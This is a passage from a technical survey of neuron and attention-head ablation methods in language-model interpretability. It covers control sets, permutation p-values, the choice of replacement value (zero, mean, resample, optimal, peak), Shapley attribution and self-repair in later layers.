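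A researcher who places the hook on the MLP's output will mistakenly zero one coordinate of that output instead of a neuron. In the preprint *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found the equivalent mistake in existing code for ablating attention heads. The hook acted after the model had mixed the heads' outputs together, so it removed a slice of the mixture instead of one head's output. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the damage measured this way had a correlation of 0.057 with the damage measured by the corrected version, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

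Huang's corrected code includes tests that would catch this. They check that the hook zeroes the requested slice and changes nothing else at that point, and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly.

### What to measure

Loss is the most sensitive general measure because it responds to every change in the probability of the correct token. But averaging it over all tokens can hide a large effect on a few of them. If zeroing a set of neurons adds 6 to the loss at one token in a thousand, the average rises by only 0.006.

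In the preprint *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) zeroed neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model that writes computer code. For each of 16 elements of Python, Wilam zeroed the 5% of neurons that responded most to it and measured the loss only at positions where Python's grammar fixes the next token. For "try" statements, the loss at those positions was 0.088 in the intact model. Zeroing the 5% raised it by 5.95 more than zeroing random sets of the same size did.

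Accuracy is easier to interpret than log-probability, but it can miss an ablation's effect. GPT-2 small got 0.0% of Huang's addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On a task that required copying a word from earlier in the prompt, it was right 99.5% of the time, and an ablation could make it much less confident without changing any answers. The log-probability of the correct answer changed in both cases, so Huang used it to choose and test heads.

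On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing scores 25% on average. If the intact model scores 30%, its score would drop by only 5 points to chance level, even if the ablation removed everything it had learned about the subject.

### How many neurons to remove

It is best to test several different numbers of neurons, because damage does not grow steadily with the number removed. In a preprint, *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) removed growing numbers of attention heads from four small models and tested them on school mathematics problems. Accuracy stayed close to its original level and then dropped sharply. In one model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing 40 of 336 heads halved accuracy. The first sweep of the 1.5-billion-parameter models used steps too large to locate the drop, so Mishra repeated it in steps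 of one head. A test that removed only 20 heads would have shown almost no damage, and one that removed 100 would have shown almost total damage, regardless of how good the ranking of heads was.

A sweep over random neurons also lets experimenters express the damage as the number of random neurons they would have to remove to match it. The preprint *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), which counts outputs of the attention matrices as neurons too, did this for a small set of neurons whose removal made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct collapse. When the experimenters chose neurons at random instead, they had to remove close to 10% of the whole model before its accuracy on all four benchmarks reached zero.

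### Controls

Removing almost any large set of neurons makes a transformer worse, so damage means little without a comparison. The preprint *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used 500 sentence pairs to find the 1% of units most involved in a grammatical phenomenon, then tested those units on 500 other pairs. Replacing their activations with an average value reduced performance by 7.88% on average. Doing the same to random units reduced it by 5.82%, almost three-quarters as much.

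Comparing the effect of ablating hubs with that of ablating random sets of the same number of neurons shows whether hubs matter more than neurons in general. But hubs may also differ from other neurons in ways unrelated to connectivity, and each such difference requires a control set matched to the hubs on that property.

Layer is the easiest property to match. For every hub, the researcher draws another neuron from the same layer. Four of Huang's five most important heads were in the first two layers of GPT-2 small, but being in an early layer didn't explain their importance. Zeroing one of the five lowered log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for heads from the same layers and 0.029 for random heads.

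Activation size matters because zeroing an activation of 10 is a larger change than zeroing one of 0.1. When Wilam selected neurons by a cruder method, which included some whose activations are large only because of their position in the text, the median excess damage over random sets rose from 0.40 to 0.73.

Variance also needs matching, because a neuron with a constant activation, like A in the toy network, contributes only a fixed shift. If the hubs' activations are so extreme that no other neurons match them, the test cannot separate the effect of connectivity from that of activation size in that model.

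Splitting the results by activation size helps check the matching. The preprint *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) did this for features, which are directions that a separately trained network finds in a model's activations. It compared features tied to a single token with other features of similar activation size. Ablating the single-token features did more damage even in the quarter of comparisons with the smallest activations, so size could not be the whole explanation. The difference was larger in the quarter with the largest activations.

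An ablation test can't show that a property matters if the controls are matched on that property. In the preprint *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), ablating one attention head of Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much damage as ablating heads with similar activation norms, but only 1.2 times as much as ablating heads with output weights of a similar norm. Large output weights therefore explain most of the difference, which weakens the claim that the head does something special. The 1.2 ratio doesn't count against the claim that components with large output weights are important, because the second comparison holds the norm of those weights roughly constant. Likewise, a study of hubs should match on write norm if it ranks neurons by correlation, but not if it ranks them by write norm.

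Ablating low-connectivity neurons also tests whether connectivity predicts importance. If it does, ablating the most weakly connected neurons should do less damage than ablating random ones, and ablating sets in between should do an intermediate amount. If ablating hubs is damaging but the damage is about the same across the rest of the ranking, then a few unusual neurons account for the result and the connectivity score is not a good general guide to importance.

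### From control sets to a p-value

Suppose a researcher zeroes a hub set and 200 random sets of the same size, and none of the random sets does as much damage as the hubs. If the hubs were no different from other neurons, each of the 201 sets would have had the same chance of being the most damaging. The probability that it would be the hub set is therefore 1/201, or about 0.005. In general, if $b$ of $m$ random sets do at least as much damage as the tested set,

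$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

Dividing $b$ by $m$ instead would give a p-value of 0 here, but 200 draws can't prove that chance never produces such a result. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) found this mistake often in published genetics research. If nine of the 200 random sets had matched the hubs, p would be 10/201, or about 0.05.

The number of control sets limits how small the p-value can get. The preprint *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) ablated 26 features that seemed to help Llama-3.3-70B notice and correct its own mistakes. The rate of self-correction fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating features with matched activation frequency and size raised it slightly, to 4.2%. With only three matched sets, this comparison alone could not give a p-value below 1/4.

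Testing several hypotheses at once takes even more controls. Wilam tested 16 sets of neurons, one for each element of Python. Ablating eight of these sets damaged the fully trained model more than ablating any of 320 random sets, so each of the eight has a p-value of 1/321. The Holm correction, which guards against chance results among many tests, multiplies the smallest of the 16 p-values by 16, giving 0.0498, just under the usual limit of 0.05. With 200 random sets, the smallest possible corrected p-value would have been 16/201, or 0.08, so none of the 16 sets could have passed.

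Ranking the sets is also safer than counting standard deviations. Wilam found that a few random sets include neurons the model depends on heavily, which gives the damage a long tail. If 199 random sets each do 0.01 of damage and one does 5, the mean is 0.035 and the standard deviation is 0.35. A hub set that does 0.5 would be only 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, which looks unremarkable, but it does more damage than 199 of the 200 random sets, so its p-value is 2/201, or about 0.01.

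A long tail also makes small numbers of controls unreliable. In a preliminary check on a model with 7 billion parameters, Mishra ablated three attention heads picked at random from the early layers. Ablating two of them made almost no difference, but ablating the third lowered accuracy by 45 points.

### Effects too small to measure

A zero-ablation test may not detect the effect of a single neuron, because that effect is smaller than the measurement error. This is one of the main findings of Mishra's preprint, which examines how reliably one can measure the importance of a reasoning model's parts. Mishra tested two models that DeepSeek had distilled, meaning trained on the output of a larger reasoning model, and two ordinary Qwen2.5 models. Each pair had one model with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The results on neurons come from only one model family, and the preprint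 gives counts for the smaller distilled model, which has 250,880 neurons.

To find the measurement floor, Mishra disturbed the model by about as much as a rounding error, which moved the loss by 0.0001. The median effect of a single neuron was 0.000024, about a quarter of that. Mishra then divided the texts into halves, ranked the neurons by importance on each half, and compared the two rankings. The same comparison for groups of neurons shows how large a group must be before the ranking means anything:

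| Neurons per group | Rank correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

For still larger groups the correlation stayed above 0.8. A list of the most important single neurons from one half of the data would therefore have been nearly useless for the other half, whereas groups of 100 kept most of their order. (These are typical neurons. A median below the floor leaves room for a handful with enormous effects.)

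Adding up the effects of ablating single neurons does not solve the problem. For 50 groups of 100 neurons, Mishra compared the effect of ablating the whole group with the sum of the individual effects. Ablating the group raised the loss in 45 cases, but the sums were negative in all 50, which would mean that removing the neurons improved the model. The two therefore had opposite signs in 90% of the groups, and the real effect was typically about a tenth the size of the sum.

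Mishra attributes this to cancellation between neurons. But random cancellation should leave some sums positive and some negative, and all 50 were negative, which looks more like a small error shared by all the single-neuron measurements. An error of 0.00002 per neuron, well below the floor, would add up to 0.002 over a group. The single-neuron effects also call for caution because Mishra names attribution patching, which approximates an ablation from derivatives, as the method for neurons. Its ranking of single neurons had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with the ranking from true ablation, too low to pass the preprint's own check. Whether the cause is cancellation or a shared error, adding up single-neuron effects is no substitute for ablating the group.

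This also means that each control set of neurons needs its own run. Huang got results for 1,000 control sets with almost no extra computation by averaging the heads' individual effects instead of running the model again. That was reasonable because heads are large enough to measure one at a time.

Mishra also warns against measuring the loss on a reasoning model's final answer. The model writes out a chain of thought first, and this usually ends by stating the answer, so the model only has to copy it. In all four models, the loss on the answer tokens was below 0.004, which corresponds to a probability of more than 99.6%. Removing the chain of thought raised the loss by 1.24 to 1.65.

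An importance score based on so little loss is mostly noise. Mishra removed the attention heads that seemed least important, scoring them on either the answer or the reasoning. In the two 1.5-billion-parameter models, removing enough heads to halve accuracy under the reasoning-based ranking lowered it by a further 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points under the answer-based ranking. The results for the 7-billion-parameter models were too variable to show which ranking was better. In one of them, the version with lower accuracy had lower loss on the reasoning text. It is therefore safest to measure the loss and also let the ablated model write its own reasoning, then check its final answers.

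### Damage to one task or to all

If zeroing a set of neurons reduces a model's accuracy at addition, the neurons might do arithmetic, or they might do something that every task needs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026, preprint) examined how often each is the case. It studied circuits, small sets of components that appear to be responsible for a behaviour, in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks included addition, logic puzzles and science questions. The circuits consisted either of attention heads and whole MLPs or of individual neurons.

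For each task they scored the units on 1,000 examples, kept the top 10% for each example, and defined the circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of these lists. They then zeroed the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Their measure of necessity includes a control set of the same size and the same mix of component types:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the control set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

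If the intact model scores 90%, and it scores 85% without the control set and 40% without the circuit, the necessity is 0.5. Most circuits had a clearly positive necessity score. Logic puzzles were an exception, although accuracy on them sometimes had little room to fall. One intact model answered only 57% of these true-or-false questions correctly, and guessing would get about 50%.

To measure specificity, Li and Subramani zeroed a task's own circuit, measured the drop in performance on that task, and subtracted the average drop on the same task from zeroing the other tasks' circuits. For circuits made of heads and whole MLPs, the difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with the other. On average, then, zeroing a task's own circuit hurt performance little more than zeroing another task's circuit did. The circuits had passed the test of necessity,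 but they shared many MLPs.

For individual neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points, so performance on a task fell much more when its own neurons were zeroed. The exception was a task where the model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Zeroing that task's own neurons had no effect. Only about 4% of the neurons that scored highly on an example belonged to the task's circuit, compared with around 80% or more for heads and MLPs.

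Larger models also contain task-specific neurons. In the preprint *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), replacing the activations of the 0.1% of neurons most important for language tasks lowered Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's scores by 19.6 points on those tasks and 0.4 points on others. Setting the activations to zero instead produced the same general pattern.

An ablation test doesn't need separate tasks if the property being studied varies by degree. Liu and colleagues checked whether zeroing their story-related neurons raised the loss more on texts that were more story-like. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between story-likeness and the increase in loss was 0.65, compared with 0.01 when they zeroed random sets of the same number of neurons.

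Evidence that components matter for one task in particular can also be fragile. Huang's five heads mattered more for copying than for addition, with a p-value of 0.078, but in a larger rerun the p-value rose to 0.274. Mishra tried to isolate neurons that matter specifically for reasoning by subtracting their importance on other text. Zeroing the top 1% by this score raised the loss on reasoning by 0.42, compared with 0.70 for the top 1% ranked without the subtraction, so the neurons most important for reasoning were largely important for other text too.

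Hub neurons may well be of this general kind, since a ranking by connectivity does not refer to any task. Ablating them would then be expected to damage every task equally. Equal damage would also occur if the ablated model had stopped producing usable text, so it helps to count the outputs that still contain a readable answer. When Mishra removed heads by the unreliable answer-based scores, the share of such outputs fell to between 56% and 64% in the 1.5-billion-parameter models. When the same number of heads were removed by the better ranking, the share stayed above 97%, even though accuracy had halved.

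## Choosing what replaces the neuron

Removing a neuron from a running model means replacing its activation with another value, and zero is only one option. In the toy network, zeroing A and zeroing B both lowered accuracy to 50%. Holding each neuron at its average activation instead shows how they differ. A's average is 2, which is its activation on every input, so it still supplies the same constant, the outputs stay at 8 and 11, and accuracy stays at 100%. B's average is 3, halfway between 0 and 6, so it now adds 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for both classes and no longer carries information about which class the input belongs to. The network outputs 9.5 every time, which is below the threshold of 10, and accuracy again falls to 50%.

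Real neurons can supply some of each. The preprint *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into an average and a deviation that depends on the input. The same split works for a neuron's activation:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both the neuron's mean activation $\mu$ and its deviation from that mean, $\delta(x)$. Mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$, so the neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream at every token, like a bias term.

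### What is wrong with zero

Later layers learned their weights with the neuron's constant output present. If a neuron adds about 5 to some direction of the residual stream at every token, a later neuron's weights and bias may work properly only when that 5 is there. Zeroing the first neuron then gives the later one an input that never occurred in training. The resulting damage adds to the first neuron's measured importance, even if that neuron carried no information.

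García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, show how large this effect can be. They tested GPT-2 small on predicting the third letter of acronyms such as CEO. Working from the last layer to the first, they ablated one attention head or MLP at a time and removed it permanently if the model's predictions barely changed. When they replaced components with zero, they could shrink the model by up to 20% before accuracy collapsed. When they replaced them with constant average values instead, a model 33% smaller still got every test item right, with all its MLPs but only 2 of its 144 heads.

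How unusual a zero activation is depends on the neuron. A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so zero may well be its most common activation. But even a common value can be unusual for a particular input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that the other neurons in a layer almost determine any one neuron's activation, so nearly every replacement creates a combination of activations that the model has never produced. The new combination does no harm if later layers respond to the old and new values in the same way.

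Training with dropout, which sets random activations to zero, could also make zero a neutral value, because the model learns to work with parts missing. But Li and Janson note that dropout also leads the model to store the same information in several places, which makes it harder to find where a computation happens.

### Five replacements

Let $M(x, a)$ be the model's output on input $x$ when the researcher forces the neuron's activation to the value $a$, and let $D$ be a set of reference texts. The main methods differ in what they put in place of $a(x)$:

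| Method | Replacement | Question it answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What happens if the neuron adds nothing at all? | None |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}[a(x')]$ | Does the model need the activation to vary? | One pass over the reference texts |
| Resample | $a(x')$, with $x'$ drawn at random from $D$ | What happens if the neuron responds to the wrong text? | A run on a second text for every text, and several draws |
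| Counterfactual | $a(\pi(x))$ | Does the model need the neuron to convey the detail that $\pi$ changes? | A suitable partner for every text |
| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,L(M(x,a), M(x))$ | How well can the model do without the neuron's information? | A separate optimisation for every set of neurons |

In counterfactual ablation, $\pi$ turns a text into a partner text that differs in one respect. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the partner could be the same sentence with other names. Good partners are easy to write for prompts that follow a template like this one, but may not exist for ordinary text. In optimal ablation, $L$ measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the intact model's predictions, $M(x)$.

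The result of mean ablation also depends on which texts are used to compute the average. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on every arithmetic problem and 0 on all other text. Its average over arithmetic problems is 5, so replacing its activation with that average doesn't change the model's arithmetic. Its average over general text is close to 0, so using that average removes a signal the model may need to recognise arithmetic. Ablating with the first average tests whether the neuron distinguishes between problems, and ablating with the second tests whether it contributes to arithmetic at all.

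Replacing an activation with an average can also preserve the information the ablation is meant to remove. Li and Janson computed a separate average for each position in the prompt. If only the longest prompt reaches the last position, the average there is that prompt's own activation, so the ablation leaves it unchanged. They avoided this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

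### Deleting information and inserting it

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of the information the neuron carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or contradict what the other components convey.

They illustrate the difference with a classifier that relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component's information, the classifier should assign each class a probability of 0.5. If the researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite.

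A slightly less confident classifier gives finite numbers. Suppose it normally gives the correct class a probability of 0.99. A neutral constant lowers that to 0.5, and the wrong value lowers it to 0.01. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is 0.64 in the first case and 4.50 in the second. If the two inputs are equally common, resample ablation inserts the wrong value half the time, so its average divergence is 2.25, about three and a half times that of the neutral constant. Spoofing accounts for all of the difference, because neither replacement tells the classifier anything about the actual input.

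This is the reason for using the best constant. Write $g(a) = \mathbb{E}_x L(M(x,a), M(x))$ for the average loss when the activation is always $a$. Any method that picks its replacement $A$ without regard to the input has a loss equal to an average of such values, and an average cannot be below the minimum:

$$\mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] \ \ge\ \min_a g(a) = g(a^*)$$

Zero, mean and resample ablation delete as much information about the input as the best constant does, so Li and Janson attribute any loss beyond the best constant's to spoofing. The best constant doesn't always remove all spoofing, because every available value might mislead the model a little. This reasoning doesn't apply to counterfactual ablation, because the partner text resembles the original and its activation can still carry information about it.

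A neuron's mean activation would be the best constant to replace it with if everything after the neuron were linear and the loss were a squared distance. Real models are far from linear, so Li and Janson start at the mean and use gradient descent to search for a better constant.

Li and Janson use $L$ to compare the ablated model with the intact model rather than with the correct answers, so the loss can never be negative. A neuron that makes the model worse would therefore count as important, because removing it changes the predictions.

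### How much the methods differ

Li and Janson applied the methods to each of the 156 attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, one at a time. The task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John with the right name. The loss in this table is the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions:

| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
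|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, almost nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from inserting a zero rather than from losing information. The correlations matter more for a study of hubs, which tests whether the best-connected neurons are also the most important. Zero ablation ranked the components quite differently from counterfactual ablation, while the rankings from mean and resample ablation were much closer to the counterfactual one.

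Ablating the median component did similar damage with the counterfactual and optimal methods, but the average loss was more than eight times as high with counterfactual ablation. A minority of components must account for that gap. They may be the ones that carry names, since inserting a different name can push the model toward a wrong answer.

The choice of ablation method also affected how poor a hand-built circuit looked. Earlier researchers had worked out by hand which parts of GPT-2 small complete these sentences. Li and Janson ablated everything outside that circuit and compared it with circuits that an automatic search had found. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, the search found smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss than the hand-built one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss.

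All of this concerns heads and whole MLPs in a small model from 2019. A neuron's constant is a single number, while a head's is a vector with more room for both good and bad values, so the best value for a neuron may improve on zero or the mean by much less. Optimal ablation also takes a lot of compute in a test with many control sets. A researcher who compares the hubs with 200 random sets has to find the best constants for all 201, since optimising only the hubs' constants would make the hubs look less important than they are.

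### The most frequent value

Another method from the same year takes less computation and replaces a neuron's activation with its most frequent value. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, call this peak ablation. They reasoned that a neuron has a default activation when the input contains nothing relevant to it. Replacing the activation with any constant removes the neuron's information, but constants further from the default add more noise. To find the peak, they sorted a neuron's activations into narrow bins and used the midpoint of the bin with the most activations.

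They tested this on "attention neurons", the individual numbers inside an attention head before its output matrix. Most had activations spread roughly symmetrically around zero, but a minority had a peak elsewhere or two peaks. The experimenters then ablated increasing numbers of randomly chosen attention neurons. The language model Mistral 7B normally predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time. When half its attention neurons were ablated, its accuracy fell to 51.3% if their activations were replaced with peak values, 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros.

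Resampling reduced accuracy to between 18% and 27%. This was an unusually harsh form of resampling, because the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. Resampling from ordinary text could lower accuracy less.

The advantage of peak values was small and did not hold everywhere. In an image model, the differences between peak, mean and zero ablation were not statistically significant. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, ablating 90% of the attention neurons reduced accuracy most with peak values, to 6.4%, compared with 10.5% with means and 11.2% with zeros.

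Pochinkov and colleagues deliberately left out MLP neurons. Many of these are close to zero on most tokens, so peak and zero ablation are practically the same for them. Peak and mean ablation could differ more. Neuron B's activation is always 0 or 6, so it never equals its mean of 3. A later layer in a real model might respond oddly to such an in-between value.

### Zeroing hundreds, shifting fifty

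An older result makes zeroing look far too weak rather than too harsh. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, studied a multilingual version of BERT. Their "neurons" are the 768 residual dimensions that represent a word after a given layer. In most of their tests, they could zero about 400 of these after layer 2, or 200 to 300 after layers 7 and 12, without increasing the model's errors.

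They then tried shifting the activations instead. To change a Spanish word from masculine to feminine, for example, they calculated the average activation of each dimension for masculine words, $q_k(z)$, and for feminine words, $q_k(z')$, and moved the dimension along the difference:

$$h_k \leftarrow h_k + \alpha_k\,\bigl(q_k(z') - q_k(z)\bigr)$$

The step size $\alpha_k$ was 8 for the dimension ranked most relevant to gender and fell to 0 for the least relevant. Shifting 50 dimensions after layer 2 raised the error rate to 49%. In 37% of all predictions, the model produced the right word with the wrong gender. Zeroing 50 dimensions from the same ranking gave an error rate of 1%, and the model never produced the right word with the wrong gender.

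This is strong evidence that the 50 dimensions influence the output, since shifting the dimensions at the bottom of the ranking had no effect. But it does not show that the model needs them. In Li and Janson's terms, a shift is deliberate spoofing. If 100 dimensions all encode that a word is masculine, the model can do without 50 of them, but its answer may change when those 50 are shifted strongly toward feminine. The shifts were also very large, up to eight times the difference between the two averages.

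The task was also easy to perform with neurons set to zero, because Antverg and Belinkov did not hide the word that the model had to predict. The model only had to reproduce a word in its input.

Later work on harder tasks found that zeroing a few residual dimensions can lower accuracy. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* tested whether seven newer and larger models still preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones after ablation. Zeroing the 1% of dimensions that responded most to a grammatical phenomenon lowered accuracy by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random dimensions. Across models, the drop from zeroing the most responsive dimensions ranged from 20.91% in Gemma to 0.76% in DeepSeek. The tolerance that Antverg and Belinkov observed therefore does not hold for all transformers, although some models come close to it.

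### The case for zero

Zero ablation needs no reference texts, so nobody can choose them badly or adjust them until the result looks right. Two laboratories that zero the same neurons in the same model on the same inputs run the same test. The preprint *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) uses zero for this reason, although it damages models by changing their weights instead of their activations. Replacing weights with the average of the whole matrix gave nearly the same results because that average was very close to zero.

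*Thinking Sparks!* defends zero ablation as a deliberately aggressive test of switching off a group of heads completely. Mean ablation often distinguished poorly between groups of heads. The preprint therefore treats a large effect as evidence only that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely, and leaves resample, counterfactual and optimal ablation to future work.

In recent studies that tried both, zero and mean ablation mostly led to the same conclusions. The preprint *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that were important for school mathematics problems. Performance on the problems fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a difference smaller than the spread between repetitions. General performance fell by 1.0% with both methods. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges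 in Large Language Models* reached the same conclusion in every domain with zero, mean and counterfactual ablation.

The best evidence for MLP neurons comes from Li and Subramani, who repeated their circuit experiments with means instead of zeros. The accuracy drops from the two replacements correlated at 0.86 and 0.80 for their two methods of finding circuits. The average necessity score was 0.49 under both replacements for the first method, and fell from 0.50 with zeros to 0.45 with means for the second. The largest differences were in the two Llama models, where necessity under the second method fell from 0.48 to 0.39 in one and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the other. These drops are noticeable, but the neurons still mattered in both models.

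This is much closer agreement than Li and Janson's results would suggest, but the two studies measured different things. Li and Subramani ablated large sets of neurons and counted wrong answers, which hides small changes in probability. Li and Janson ablated one component at a time and measured every change. Ablation methods can agree on whether a large set matters and still disagree about which of its members matter most.

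Zeroing can still give less stable results. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a preprint on adapting models to languages with little training data, found that zeroing attention heads was more disruptive than replacing them with means. Its measure of how well a set of heads works alone also varied more under zeroing, so the preprint used zero ablation as a secondary check.

### When the choice can reverse a conclusion

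How far each method moves an activation depends on the activation's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The average squared change is

$$\text{zero: } \mu^2 + \sigma^2 \qquad \text{mean: } \sigma^2 \qquad \text{resample: } 2\sigma^2$$

For neuron B, where both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are 3, these come to 18, 9 and 18. For neuron A, where $\mu$ is 2 and $\sigma$ is 0, they come to 4, 0 and 0. The size of the change shows where to expect the ablation methods to disagree, though it doesn't measure the damage. Zeroing makes less than twice the squared change of mean ablation when $\mu$ is smaller than $\sigma$, but 101 times the change when $\mu$ is ten times $\sigma$. Massive activations are the extreme case, because they are huge and nearly constant.

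This matters especially for hubs that researchers find through correlations. Correlation subtracts each neuron's mean, so the ranking depends only on how activations vary. Zeroing a hub removes both that variation and the neuron's mean activation, which did not affect the ranking. Mean ablation matches the ranking more closely because it removes only the variation.

The replacement can also alter a conclusion by changing how much damage the random control ablations do. In the study of syntactic agreement, ablating the selected dimensions did more damage than ablating random ones, whether the replacements were averages or zeros, but the two methods may not always give the same result. Suppose researchers use one average over many dimensions instead of a separate one for each. A few very large activations can pull that average away from zero, so a dimension that normally stays near zero receives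 a value it never has. Ablating random dimensions then does extra damage, which can hide a real difference between them and the selected ones.

The inequality behind optimal ablation implies that if replacing the neurons' activations with some constant leaves the model's performance on a task intact, the model does not need the information in those activations for that task, even if another constant does great damage. A harmless zero ablation is therefore enough to show that the information is not needed, but a harmful one does not show that it is needed, because the neurons may only have supplied a constant, as A did. Before concluding that hubs carry information the model needs, a researcher should repeat the test on the hubs and the control sets, replacing each neuron's activation with its own mean. If the hubs' excess damage disappears, the conclusion depended on using zero as the replacement.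 If the excess shrinks but remains, optimal ablation can show whether a better constant would remove the rest.

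## When other neurons hide the loss

A harmless ablation shows that the model can do without a neuron, but not that the neuron does nothing. In the toy network, B and its exact copy D each score 0 when zeroed alone, but zeroing both lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points.

### Dividing the loss between neurons

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, gives such neurons a share of the credit. The experimenter removes the neurons one at a time, records how much performance drops at each step, and averages each neuron's drop over all possible orders of removal. If A stays in place, B and D can be removed in two orders. In either order, the first removal has no effect and the second lowers performance by 50 points. Each neuron's average is therefore 25 points, half of the total.

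Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied this idea to image networks. They write the value of neuron $i$ as

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{|N|-1}{|S|}}$$

where $N$ is the set of all neurons, $V(S)$ is the network's performance when only the neurons in $S$ remain, and the bars count the members of a set. Exact copies always get equal shares, because they make the same difference to every subset of the other neurons.

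A share of one half does not reveal how two neurons work together, however. In each of these cases the pair is worth 50 points:

| How the two neurons work | Loss from zeroing one | Loss from zeroing both | Shapley value of each | Joint loss minus the two single losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 50 | 25 | +50 |
| Both are needed | 50 | 50 | 25 | −50 |
| Each adds its own part | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0 |

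If you know only that a neuron's value is 25, you can't tell whether zeroing it alone would cause a loss of 0, 25 or 50 points. The joint loss distinguishes the three cases.

The result also depends on what replaces the removed neurons' activations. If A is included in the calculation and every removed neuron is set to zero, A gets 33.3 points, and B and D get 8.3 each. If every removed neuron is set to its mean activation instead, A gets 0 points, and B and D get 25 each. Ghorbani and Zou used mean activations.

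The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because the number of subsets doubles with each additional neuron. Ghorbani and Zou therefore averaged over a random sample of orders. They also stopped measuring an order once the network's accuracy had collapsed, and spent most of the sampling on neurons that might belong in the top 100. Their "neurons" were filters, units that each detect one pattern across a whole image. Inception-v3 has 17,216 of them. Removing the ten with the highest values lowered the network's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters did not change it.

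A language model with 98,304 neurons would need up to 98,304 runs over the test texts for each order. Most of those runs would also use a model that had already lost many neurons, which is a strange way to judge what the intact model needs. The preprint *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) nevertheless ranks neurons this way in networks that learn one task after another.

### Later layers that respond

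B and D are always active together. In a transformer, a later component can also change its behavior after an ablation and restore part of the lost output. This is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues called one form of it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

"The Hydra Effect" studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. It replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, and measured how this changed each later layer's direct effect on the model's top answer.

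After an ablation, a later attention layer in some cases contributed more to the answer than it had in the intact model. The late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Later layers compensated more when the ablated layer had contributed more, and at layer 23 of 32 a linear fit between the two explained 92% of the variance. The compensation was incomplete on average, so the ablations still did some damage.

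These two responses imply different things about how important the ablated part is, as an example adapted from McGrath and colleagues shows. Suppose a component adds 3 to a logit.

- **Erasure:** a later component always subtracts whatever the earlier one added. The sum is 3 − 3 = 0 before the ablation and 0 − 0 = 0 after it.
- **Backup:** a later component adds nothing while the earlier one adds 3, and adds 3 itself when the earlier one is missing. The sum is 3 + 0 = 3 before and 0 + 3 = 3 after.

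The total effect of the ablation is zero in both cases. With erasure, zero is the component's correct net contribution, because its 3 never reached the output. With a backup, the component did produce the output, and the effect is zero only because the model had another way to produce it.

Researchers who had earlier found backup heads in GPT-2 small suspected that dropout caused them. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would have an effect similar to dropout's, but they did not test this.

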